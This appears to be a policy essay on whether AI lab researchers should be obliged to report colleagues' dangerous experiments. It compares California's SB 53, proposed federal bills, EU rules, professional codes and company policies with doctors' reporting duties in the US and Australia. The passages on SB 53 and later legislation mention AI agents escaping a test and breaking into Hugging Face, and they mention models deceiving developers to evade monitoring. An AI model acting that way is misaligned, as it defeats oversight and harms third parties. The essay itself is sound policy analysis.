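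A moral judgment can take account of details that a rule cannot. Bouville quotes the ethicist Mike Martin, who thinks we must judge obligations to blow the whistle in context rather than by a general rule, and must consider the burdens on whistleblowers and their families. A researcher knows how sure she was of the danger, how her manager reacts to bad news and who depends on her salary. A tribunal would have to work these things out afterwards, perhaps after a disaster that made the warning signs look obvious.

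Who gets blamed would also depend largely on luck. Bouville compares someone who knew of wrongdoing and said nothing with someone who never found out but would have kept just as quiet. Only the first is blamed, though they differ only by chance. A penalty for staying silent would make that luck matter more, and it would give researchers a reason not to read their colleagues' logs.

Enforcement can also make reporting easier. A researcher who has to report can tell her colleague that she had no choice, which makes the report seem less disloyal. Anyone who wants to back the moral obligation with a penalty needs to show that this effect outweighs the incentive to look away, and that the threat of punishment brings in useful warnings that protection alone would not. Moral arguments cannot settle either point, because both depend largely on how people behave.

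## What do laws, codes and company policies already say about reporting at AI labs?

A researcher who keeps quiet about a colleague's dangerous experiment breaks no AI law in California, New York or the European Union. These laws require companies to report some incidents, and several rules protect employees who choose to speak up. The computing profession's ethics codes come closer to a duty to report, but they bind only members of voluntary societies.

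### What California requires of companies

The most important American law in force is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The act sets no penalty for an employee who knew about the incident and did not report it.

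Most incidents count only once somebody has been hurt. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts without any injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

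OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, did not meet this definition. The deception category might apply, since the agents used an unauthorised channel and the test was meant to measure cyberattacks, not attempts to fool OpenAI. But a regulator would have to show that the agents deceived the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

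SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident, and a company usually discovers one because someone on its staff notices it. If one engineer sees an incident and tells nobody, the company can plausibly say that its 15 days to report it have not begun. A cynical company might therefore prefer not to hear about incidents, though a cautious one would want its engineers to speak up quickly.

SB 53 lets a large developer decide whether to require its researchers to report hazards to a safety lead. The developer must publish a safety framework describing how it identifies and responds to incidents, and it must comply with what it publishes. If the framework included a reporting rule, the company could be fined for ignoring that rule, but the researchers would face only whatever discipline the company chose to impose.

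### Who can safely warn the authorities

SB 53 separately protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not stop these employees from disclosing certain dangers, or retaliate if they do. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives companies' incident reports.

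The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

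The harm must also come about in one of the ways the act lists. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human directs does not fit the second description, however large.

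Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates such a danger or a breach of the act. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken, so the channel has to let the company reply to someone whose name it does not know. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

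An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can block the dismissal while the case continues and can order the company to pay her legal fees. The act requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities", but its section on whistleblowers does not require employees to report anything.

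California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects employees who reasonably believe the law has been violated and report it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation, even when reporting is part of their job. SB 53 makes this law more useful at AI companies by creating new violations to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a covered developer, whatever their role, can now report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, an incident the company failed to disclose, or a breach of the company's own safety framework.

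Section 1102.5 may protect a peer report better than SB 53 does. The researcher with the two log entries may not be a covered employee under SB 53, and damage to one stranger's computer would fall far short of that law's billion-dollar threshold. But breaking into somebody else's computer can be a crime. If she reasonably believes that this is happening, section 1102.5 protects her when she tells her manager. It would not protect her if the experiment were dangerous but legal.

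### The case against SB 53, and for it

The Institute for Law & AI mainly criticizes SB 53 for putting the burden of warning about catastrophic risks on a poorly defined group of employees. Companies must report incidents, but they have no general duty to tell the state when one of their projects poses a specific and substantial danger. Employees therefore have to decide whether to warn the authorities, and they risk their careers if they do.

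The criticism is mostly right, but large developers must submit quarterly summaries, from which the state can learn about dangers they have assessed. The state learns much less about dangers that a developer has not recognised or that have arisen since the last summary, and a colleague's warning would be most useful in these cases.

Nobody yet knows how many employees the act covers. The Institute points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since they help to prevent unauthorised access to model weights. A narrow reading could include only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. AI companies often use contractors to test models, but the act excludes contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are employees. It also does not protect employees whose contracts are not under California law.

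The Institute calls the threshold unprecedented and expects it to discourage warnings. An employee who thinks an experiment might kill 49 people cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk clause, and few people could tell in advance whether an accident would kill 49 or 51. The Institute also notes that an employee may use the anonymous channel on a good-faith belief but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If her belief is sincere but poorly supported and her name leaks, the company may have a defence.

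The fine for retaliation is also small, at up to $10,000 per violation. That is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the threat of a lawsuit by the employee probably matters more. A report may also achieve little. According to the Institute, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

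SB 53 can reasonably be defended. California previously protected reports of illegality but not reports of legal dangers, so even the act's narrow catastrophic-risk clause adds some protection. The Institute accepts that the people responsible for incidents are probably the best placed to recognise them, which should make their reports better informed. It also praises the reasonable-cause standard, the choice between internal and external channels, and the requirement that directors receive employees' concerns every quarter. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

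SB 53 is vague about whom it covers, which would be a more serious fault if it punished people for staying silent. An information-security engineer might then not know whether she could be punished until a court decided what "responsible for" meant.

### "Substantial and specific danger" in Congress

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025), which has five cosponsors from both parties, would set a lower threshold. It would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, an AI-related violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

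The federal appeals court that hears government employees' whistleblower cases explained the phrase in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). A chief of the US Park Police had told a newspaper that understaffing was making parks and roads less safe. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how bad it would be. A vague fear about the distant future is unlikely to qualify, but the danger does not have to threaten thousands of people. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

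The researcher with the two log entries would have a fair case under this test. Any harm would come within days, and an attack on a stranger's computer is a definite kind of harm. Her case is weakest on likelihood, because there may be an innocent explanation, but S.1792 would require only a reasonable belief.

Read strictly, the bill protects someone who reports a *failure to respond* to a danger. A researcher who tells her manager about a hazard in a colleague's work before anyone has had a chance to deal with it might therefore have to argue that the colleague had already failed to respond by carrying on. A court would probably be sympathetic, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

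In other respects the bill offers more protection than SB 53. It covers contractors and former staff and protects reports to members of Congress. Someone who suffers retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. They would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Contracts could not waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. This provision addresses the 2024 open letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) also gives that complaint as a reason for the bill.

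In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think that the bill meets most of the requirements of strong whistleblower legislation. But they find gaps in its protection, including for some evaluators contracted to test companies' models and for employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap is odd, because SB 53 is a state law. An employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken it would be protected only if she could show that she was also reporting a federal violation, a security lapse or a neglected danger.

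The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee the day it was introduced and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, writing on August 20, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

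Whistleblower protection is also part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would ban retaliation against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unlike SB 53, it would not require companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel or tell staff about their rights. It would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing that suspension, and the act was still a discussion draft on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

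The draft would impose a duty to report on outside auditors, but not on researchers or engineers, who may notice a problem first. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors from outside the company. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these auditors could refer violations to the federal or state attorneys general, and would have to do so in matters involving an imminent catastrophic risk.

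In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so it fits the Hugging Face incident much better than California's definition does. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited that break-out as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

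The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, including its development and internal use, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. California's law doesn't give anyone that power.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could displace much of California's SB 53. But it would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, such as section 1102.5. California employees could still report illegal conduct under that section, including breaches of the new federal rules. Neither the Act's incident-reporting rules nor any of the whistleblower proposals would require an individual researcher to report a colleague.

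### New York and other states

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The obligation again falls on the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's detailed comparison covers whistleblower provisions in California's law and in an Illinois bill, SB 315, but none in the RAISE Act.

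New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it extends to contractors and can cover significant harm to a single person. A contractor in New York who warns about a legal but dangerous experiment may therefore have better protection than a safety engineer in San Francisco.

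Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, Broadband Breakfast reported, and the bill died in the senate. A law that punished researchers for failing to report would probably meet more resistance than this bill, which protected people who chose to report.

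### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. The directive protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but it does not require them to report. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

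The EU Whistleblower Directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do. People may also go straight to a public authority, which has the same deadlines but can extend the three months to six in justified cases. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has its own reporting tool. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

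Three months is a long time in AI development. About six weeks passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet and the attack on Hugging Face, so a company could have met both European deadlines and still given its first substantive answer well after the attack. Under California's rule of monthly updates, it would have had to give at least one answer before then. None of these deadlines obliges the company to pause the work while it investigates.

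Article 87 is limited in much the same way as section 1102.5, because it covers infringements and not dangers as such. The limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who sees her company ignore such a risk can often report that as an infringement. The act also requires these providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As in California, that duty falls on the company.

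### What the professional codes ask

The strongest statement of an individual duty comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. Its 2018 code of ethics gives computing professionals an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and says they may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. The code also warns that careless reports can do harm, and tells members to assess the situation before reporting.

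The threshold here is far lower than any in SB 53. "Any signs" of a risk that "might" result in harm would include the two log entries, and perhaps half the odd results in an AI company's logs. A rule this broad can work as advice, because members can interpret it sensibly, but punishing people under it would be unfair, because almost every researcher would soon break it.

The ACM's code requires members to report dangerous systems but makes reporting colleagues optional. Members who recognise a breach of the code should try to resolve it, including by talking to the person responsible when that is reasonable, and should "consider reporting the violation to the ACM". In practice a researcher often cannot report a dangerous system without also reporting the colleague who built it, because everyone on the team knows whose experiment it is.

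The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a similar code. Its members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also promise to support colleagues in following the code, to try to ensure that people uphold it, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The code does not specify whom to tell, so members must decide whether to go to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper.

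Both societies can discipline members, most seriously by expelling them. Expulsion would embarrass a researcher who cared about the society, but she could keep working, because AI companies do not require their researchers to belong to either one. The codes therefore set out what the profession thinks its members owe the public, but most AI researchers do not need to worry about being penalised under them.

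### What the companies tell their staff

Employers can impose a more serious penalty, dismissal, but the published policies of the leading AI companies mostly describe reporting as something employees are free to do. OpenAI, which has published a policy on raising concerns, said in July 2024 that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, provided a process through which staff "may" anonymously tell a designated officer about possible breaches of the policy. Microsoft's safety framework gives employees the "ability" to report.

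Google, which owns DeepMind, comes closest to instructing employees to report. Its general code of conduct tells employees who think that a fellow Googler or the company is falling short, "don't be silent", and Google can discipline people who break the code. But the sentence reads as encouragement and is not specific to AI, and "falling short" could cover anything from an improper expenses claim to a model that has escaped the company's control. A researcher could reasonably read it without expecting to be dismissed for staying silent.

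These documents differ in what they let people report. Anthropic's process was for reporting breaches of its own policy, so a researcher worried about an experiment the policy allowed would have had to raise it another way. Google's wording covers almost any worry about a colleague but doesn't specify how dangerous the work must be. SB 53 has reduced these differences in California by requiring every large developer to offer an anonymous channel for reporting the most serious dangers.

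Employers can also punish silence without a written rule. Most employment in California is at will, so a company can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid. If a researcher hid a colleague's reckless experiment and it went wrong, her manager could probably dismiss her immediately. That possibility may make some people speak up, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to report because researchers would not know in advance what they had to report, to whom or by when. The manager who dismissed the researcher might also be the one who had approved the experiment.

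## Do doctors report colleagues when they are obliged to?

Many US states require doctors to report colleagues whose drinking, drug use or illness makes them unsafe. The American Medical Association's *Reporting Incompetent or Unethical Behaviors by Colleagues* (2022) extends the obligation to any incompetent or unethical conduct that may put patients at risk. Surveys of doctors therefore give some idea of how people behave under a duty to report, though they mostly record what doctors say about themselves.

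### What American doctors say they did

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, reports a 2009 survey of US doctors in seven specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 replied. The questions covered colleagues whose judgment had suffered from illness, alcohol or drugs, and those who lacked the skill to practise safely.

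About 64% of the doctors completely agreed that they should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. The researchers grouped those who agreed "somewhat" with those who disagreed, because only complete agreement matches the profession's ethical standards, DesRoches told ABC News (2010). More than 64% therefore supported the duty at least somewhat, but many doctors wanted exceptions.

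In the previous three years, 309 of the doctors (17%, after weighting) had known directly of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. About two thirds of them (204) said they had reported the most recent one to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

In *Physicians reluctant to report impaired colleagues, study says* (O'Reilly, 2010), AMA trustee Edward Langston said these results showed that the vast majority of doctors were doing the right thing, because only 5% of all those surveyed had failed to report someone. His arithmetic is right, but the doctors surveyed include the 83% who had nobody to report. Among doctors who did have someone to report, one in three had not done so.

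The researchers also asked the 309 doctors whether any of seven reasons had stopped them from reporting a colleague during those three years. Doctors could choose more than one.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
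| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% |
| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

These percentages are shares of all the doctors who knew of such a colleague, including the two thirds who reported, though O'Reilly wrongly gives them as shares of the doctors who stayed silent. Each reason was therefore probably a good deal more common among the silent doctors than the table suggests. The exact shares among them are unknown, because the question about reasons covered three years and the question about reporting covered only the latest case.

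The most common reason may sometimes be a good one, since one report may be enough when four people see a surgeon operate drunk. But the survey could not check whether anyone else had acted, and if each of the four witnesses leaves it to the others, nobody will report the surgeon.

The belief that nothing would happen is easier to change. DesRoches and colleagues recommend telling doctors, in confidence, what came of their reports. The AMA already asks whoever receives a report to tell the doctor who made it once they have taken appropriate action, unless the report was anonymous. Fear of retribution was only the third most common reason for not reporting, which is surprising given how much of the debate about whistleblowers concerns retaliation. Legal protection alone would not have addressed the two more common reasons.

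Doctors who worked alone or with one partner were much less likely to report a dangerous colleague than doctors in larger workplaces. Of those who knew of such a colleague, only 44% had reported the person, compared with 76% in hospitals or clinics, 77% in universities or medical schools, and 71% in group practices. The medical school figure is rough because it represents only 24 doctors, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between hospitals and small practices. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that isolated doctors may not know the procedure, or may fear losing referrals they depend on from other doctors.

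Doctors who had trained abroad were also less likely to report than those who had trained in the US (45% against 73%). Doctors from under-represented ethnic minorities were less likely to report too (47% against 68%), although they supported the duty and felt prepared for it about as much as others did. The researchers wonder whether these doctors feel more exposed to retribution. If so, the duty is hardest to meet for people whose positions are least secure. AI companies, which recruit heavily from abroad, could have the same problem.

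### What self-reported answers can show

Doctors know they are supposed to report, so some who stayed silent probably did not admit it. DesRoches and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of how many stayed silent as a minimum. About a third of the eligible doctors never replied, and the researchers could correct for this only imperfectly.

Nobody checked whether the colleagues were actually dangerous. A doctor may have called someone incompetent over an honest disagreement about a diagnosis. Some doctors may therefore have been right not to report, and some reports may have been mistaken. The survey measures underreporting only as the gap between what doctors believed and what they did about it, so it misses any dangerous doctor whom no colleague noticed.

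The survey also can't show how much difference a duty makes, because it did not compare states that require reports with states that don't. The doctors who reported might have done so without any obligation. It does show that doctors can often fail to report colleagues even when the duty to do so is widely known.

An earlier survey by the same research group, *Professionalism in Medicine* (Campbell, Regan and colleagues, 2007), found an even wider gap between belief and behaviour. Of the 1,662 American doctors who replied, 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered such a colleague had not always done so.

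The drop from 45% to 33% between the two surveys does not show that doctors became less likely to stay silent, because the surveys asked different questions. The earlier one asked how often doctors had reported such colleagues, and the 45% included everyone who answered "usually", "sometimes" or "never", according to the Commonwealth Fund. A doctor who had reported four out of five colleagues was therefore included. The later survey asked only about the most recent case, so the same doctor might have counted as someone who reports. DesRoches told O'Reilly that the results were not comparable.

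The researchers disagreed about the remedy. David Blumenthal, who worked on the 2007 survey, wanted doctors to take their own standards more seriously, and said that even a "monstrous" regulatory apparatus would not solve the problem, according to KFF Health News' *Physicians Often Do Not Follow Professional Standards, Study Finds*. Three years later, DesRoches and colleagues concluded that the profession needed stronger outside regulation. Their data supports part of each view. Large numbers of doctors already endorsed the standard, so urging them further seems unlikely to achieve much, but a regulator depends on someone reporting the problem.

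### Quiet alternatives to a report

Doctors who do not report a colleague may still stop referring patients to that person. In *Professional values and reported behaviours of doctors in the USA and UK*, Roland, Rao and colleagues compared the 2009 American answers with those of 1,078 British doctors. Among doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague, 72% of the Americans had stopped referring patients to that colleague, compared with only 17% of the British, perhaps because the National Health Service gives British doctors less choice about where patients go.

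Avoiding a colleague in this way protects the doctor's own patients but leaves other patients at risk. It may also make reporting seem less urgent, because the doctor has already done something. More than half of the doctors who had not reported a colleague had talked to the colleague about the problem.

Reporting rates in the two countries were similar, at 73% in Britain and 65% in the US. Fear of retribution was more common among the British doctors (34%, against 12% in the US), but few doctors answered this question and the difference was not statistically significant. Roland and colleagues link the higher British figure to the harsh treatment of whistleblowers described in the British medical press. Only 40% of the British doctors surveyed replied.

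More recent surveys mostly ask what doctors would do. In 2022 the medical website Medscape surveyed 4,151 American doctors. Of these, 32% said they would definitely report a colleague who was impaired at work by drink, drugs or illness, and another 56% said they would do so after talking to the colleague first (Becker's Hospital Review, *4,100 physicians on 2022's toughest ethical issues*, 2022). Only 2% said they would not (Becker's ASC Review, *88% of physicians would report a colleague working under the influence*).

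These answers look much better than the 2009 results, but they describe a hypothetical case. In an earlier Medscape survey, 78% said they would report, and DesRoches commented that hypothetical questions often produce "an idealized answer" (Reese (2018), *Would You Report an Impaired Physician?*). The 2022 survey is better evidence of how doctors would like to proceed than of what they actually do. Most would rather speak to the colleague before going to an authority, and a duty to report immediately would rule that out.

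### Australia's mandatory notifications

Since 2010 Australia has had one of the broadest duties to report in medicine. Registered health practitioners, including doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists, must notify the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), and so must their employers. Ahpra keeps the national register and works with the boards that license each profession.

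Four kinds of conduct can trigger the duty. Ahpra's *Guidelines* (2020) set a different threshold for each, and separate thresholds for practitioners who learn of the problem while treating the colleague.

| Conduct | A colleague or employer must report if | A treating practitioner must report if |
|---|---|---|
| Practising with an impairment | the public is at risk of substantial harm | the public is at substantial risk of harm |
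| Practising while intoxicated | it happens | the public is at substantial risk of harm |
| Significant departure from professional standards | the public is at risk of harm | the public is at substantial risk of harm |
| Sexual misconduct connected to practice | it happens | it has happened, is happening or might happen |

The order of the words in the first row matters. A small chance that an impaired surgeon will kill someone is a risk of substantial harm, so a fellow surgeon might have to report it. The surgeon's own psychiatrist would have to report it only if harm were much more likely.

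The person reporting needs a "reasonable belief", which generally means direct knowledge of the incident. Suspicion, rumour and gossip are not enough. They must report as soon as practicable, and the law protects them from being sued or prosecuted if they act in good faith. They do not have to report if they reasonably believe somebody else has already notified Ahpra of the same concern. This exception resembles the American doctors' most common reason for not reporting, but it is stricter, because a vague sense that someone is dealing with the problem would not qualify.

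Ahpra received 819 mandatory notifications between November 2011 and December 2012, excluding those in New South Wales, which handles them separately. About 62% concerned departures from professional standards, most often in clinical care. Another 17% concerned impairment, 13% intoxication and 8% sexual misconduct. In one case a surgeon smelled of alcohol and reacted slowly during an operation, and a breath test confirmed that he was drunk. Fellow practitioners and employers each made 46% of the notifications, and treating practitioners made nearly all the rest. Half of the notifications reached Ahpra within 18 days of the alleged conduct.

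Four out of five reports were about someone in the reporter's own profession, although critics had feared that practitioners would use the duty as a weapon in disputes between professions. Reports within a profession can still be malicious, because a surgeon's most likely rival is another surgeon. Doctors elsewhere do complain of malice. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 doctors, 62% reported that hospitals were inconsistent in applying a process for reviewing doctors' work, and one wrote that the "Chair targets enemies". The survey is poor evidence of how common such abuse is, because doctors with a grievance may have been the most likely to take part.

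The Australian figures suggest that underreporting is the larger problem. Nurses see a great deal of doctors' work, but only 3% of the reports came from a nurse about a doctor. South Australia also had nearly five times as many reports per practitioner as the Northern Territory, after adjustment for differences between practitioners, although the same duty applied in both. Differences in conduct might explain some of that gap, but differences in awareness of the law and willingness to report probably explain some too.

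By a conservative estimate, at least 1,000 Australian doctors are impaired in their work at some point each year. Only 216 of the 819 reports were about doctors, and most of the reports concerned something other than impairment. The comparison is rough, partly because the estimate includes New South Wales and the reports don't. Many impaired doctors also don't meet the threshold for reporting, since practitioners don't have to report a colleague who is on sick leave or whose treatment keeps the risk under control. Even so, Ahpra seems unlikely to have heard about most of the dangerous ones.

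Notifications of all kinds to Ahpra have since grown, reaching 13,327 in 2024/25, about 19% more than the year before, according to Lander & Rogers' *Regulatory update*. This increase does not show that practitioners have become more willing to report each other, because the total includes complaints from patients. Mandatory notifications were only 11% of the total when MDA National (2020), a medical insurer, described the scheme.

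### When the colleague is also a patient

The most disputed part of the Australian law was the duty it placed on practitioners to report colleagues they were treating. A doctor with depression or an addiction might avoid seeing a psychiatrist who could be obliged to report her, and keep treating patients as her condition got worse. MDA National's *Mandatory Reporting a Medico Legal Adviser's Perspective* (2013) warned of this and argued that telling doctors not to fear the law would not help. It also warned that doctors might stop discussing their mistakes with colleagues.

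Practitioners rarely reported colleagues they were treating, and the reports they did make were mostly about severe cases. Treating practitioners made 64 of the 846 mandatory reports that Ahpra received between November 2011 and January 2013. Only 14 of the 64 came from the patient's regular doctor or other usual carer. More often the report came from a psychiatrist or another doctor who was meeting the patient for the first time, commonly after an emergency admission to hospital. In 50 of the 64 cases there was an obstacle to managing the danger through treatment alone, such as a patient who did not understand how ill they were or who lied to obtain drugs.

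The consequences were also milder than many doctors feared. The boards had decided 55 of these cases by November 2014. They took no further action in 24, agreed voluntary arrangements such as monitoring or treatment in 16, and placed conditions on the practitioner's licence in 12. Only two cases ended in a fine or reprimand.

These records cannot settle the argument, because a doctor who avoided treatment for fear of a report would not appear in them. There are anecdotal reports that some services for sick doctors had fewer referrals after the law began, but many doctors were reluctant to seek care long before 2010. A law can deter people from seeking help because of what they believe about it, even if it seldom affects those who do seek help.

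On March 1, 2020, Australia introduced the higher thresholds for treating practitioners, except for sexual misconduct. The change applied everywhere but Western Australia, which already exempted treating practitioners. According to the insurer MIPS, the change also shifted their attention from harm the patient might have caused in the past to present and future danger. Ahpra (2020) hoped that this would give practitioners the confidence to seek help. Australian medical students still wanted the Western Australian exemption to apply nationally, according to AMSA's *Medical Student Registration and Mandatory Reporting 2022* (2023).

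### Treatment in place of discipline

Physician health programmes in the US try to make reporting less frightening by changing what happens afterwards. They arrange treatment for doctors with an addiction or another illness and then monitor them, for example with drug tests, often while the doctors keep their licences. The AMA describes reporting as partly a way to get colleagues this help. A doctor who reports a friend to such a programme can reasonably feel that she is looking after him. Most states also give legal immunity to doctors who report, according to Mansky (2010), who ran Nevada's programme.

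Supporters say the programmes work. A Dr Cohen, who also taught law at Georgetown University, told MDedge that over 90% of drug-abusing doctors who enter treatment return to practice. This is one person's claim and should carry little weight. Returning to practice is also an easier test than staying well, and doctors have unusually strong reasons to finish treatment because their careers depend on it.

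Critics object to that same pressure. MDedge's *Physician impairment* reports that several states protect the licences of doctors who seek treatment voluntarily, but some require impaired doctors to accept treatment and monitoring to keep their licences. A doctor who can refuse only by giving up her profession has not freely chosen to be treated. The pressure is easier to defend for a surgeon who operates drunk than for a doctor whose illness has never affected a patient. One family doctor complained to Medscape that some people end up in monitoring programmes designed for substance abuse even though they have never had that problem.

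This reputation can discourage reports. Reese quotes a surgeon who compared formal reporting to "unleashing the hounds", and an emergency doctor who had reported a colleague and regretted how the state board handled it, because the colleague lost his licence without getting the treatment he needed. Still, only 9% of the doctors in the 2009 survey who knew of a dangerous colleague gave excessive punishment as a reason for not reporting. Gentler consequences would help in those cases, but would do little to persuade a doctor who assumes that someone else has already reported the colleague.

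### Hospitals and AI labs

AI researchers, like doctors, can judge work that outsiders can't, and they see a lot of it. Anaesthetists spend their days watching other doctors operate, and in the 2009 survey they were the specialists most likely to know of a dangerous colleague (26%, compared with 9% of paediatricians). An AI researcher who shares code and logs with her team is in a position more like an anaesthetist's than a paediatrician's.

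She also works in a large organisation with managers and perhaps a safety team. This is encouraging, because hospital doctors reported much more often than doctors in small practices. But an AI company may well have approved the dangerous experiment, whereas a hospital has seldom approved the conduct its doctors report.

If a hospital does nothing, a doctor can usually go to the licensing board, which can stop the colleague from practising. Australian boards took immediate action in 19 of the 64 cases that treating practitioners reported. AI has no such board. Even if it did, suspending a researcher might not end the danger as it does with a surgeon, because a training run can continue without the person who started it.

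Doctors also usually know who is in danger. A nurse who sees a surgeon's hands shaking can name the patient, and an investigator can later check the patient's records. The people at risk from an AI experiment are mostly strangers to the researcher, and there may be no injury to investigate before an accident. The researcher therefore has less evidence to offer and may feel less urgency to report.

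Medicine and AI research differ most in their professional standards. Under Ahpra's guidelines, a significant departure from professional standards must be obvious to any reasonable practitioner, and innovative treatment does not count if it meets accepted standards. Even doctors find this hard to apply. NEJM Clinician suggested that some doctors in the 2009 survey might have stayed silent because incompetence is seldom clear-cut. Nearly all frontier AI research is innovative, and much of it has no accepted standard to depart from. Departure from standards is the ground for most of Australia's reports, but it would be very difficult to use at an AI lab.

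Australia's rule on intoxication would be easier to adapt. A nurse does not have to estimate the chance that a drunk surgeon will harm someone, because working drunk is enough to require a report. An AI lab could similarly require staff to report any colleague who switches off required monitoring, without asking them to estimate the chance of harm.

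## How has the lawyers' duty to report each other worked?

American lawyers have had a professional duty to expose corrupt colleagues since 1908, when the American Bar Association (ABA) included it in its canons of ethics, according to Fucile's *Tough Call* (2022). The duty attracted little attention until 1988, when the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for keeping quiet about another lawyer's theft. Illinois has since published figures on how often lawyers report each other, which give some idea of what happens when a court enforces such a duty.

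### What Model Rule 8.3 requires

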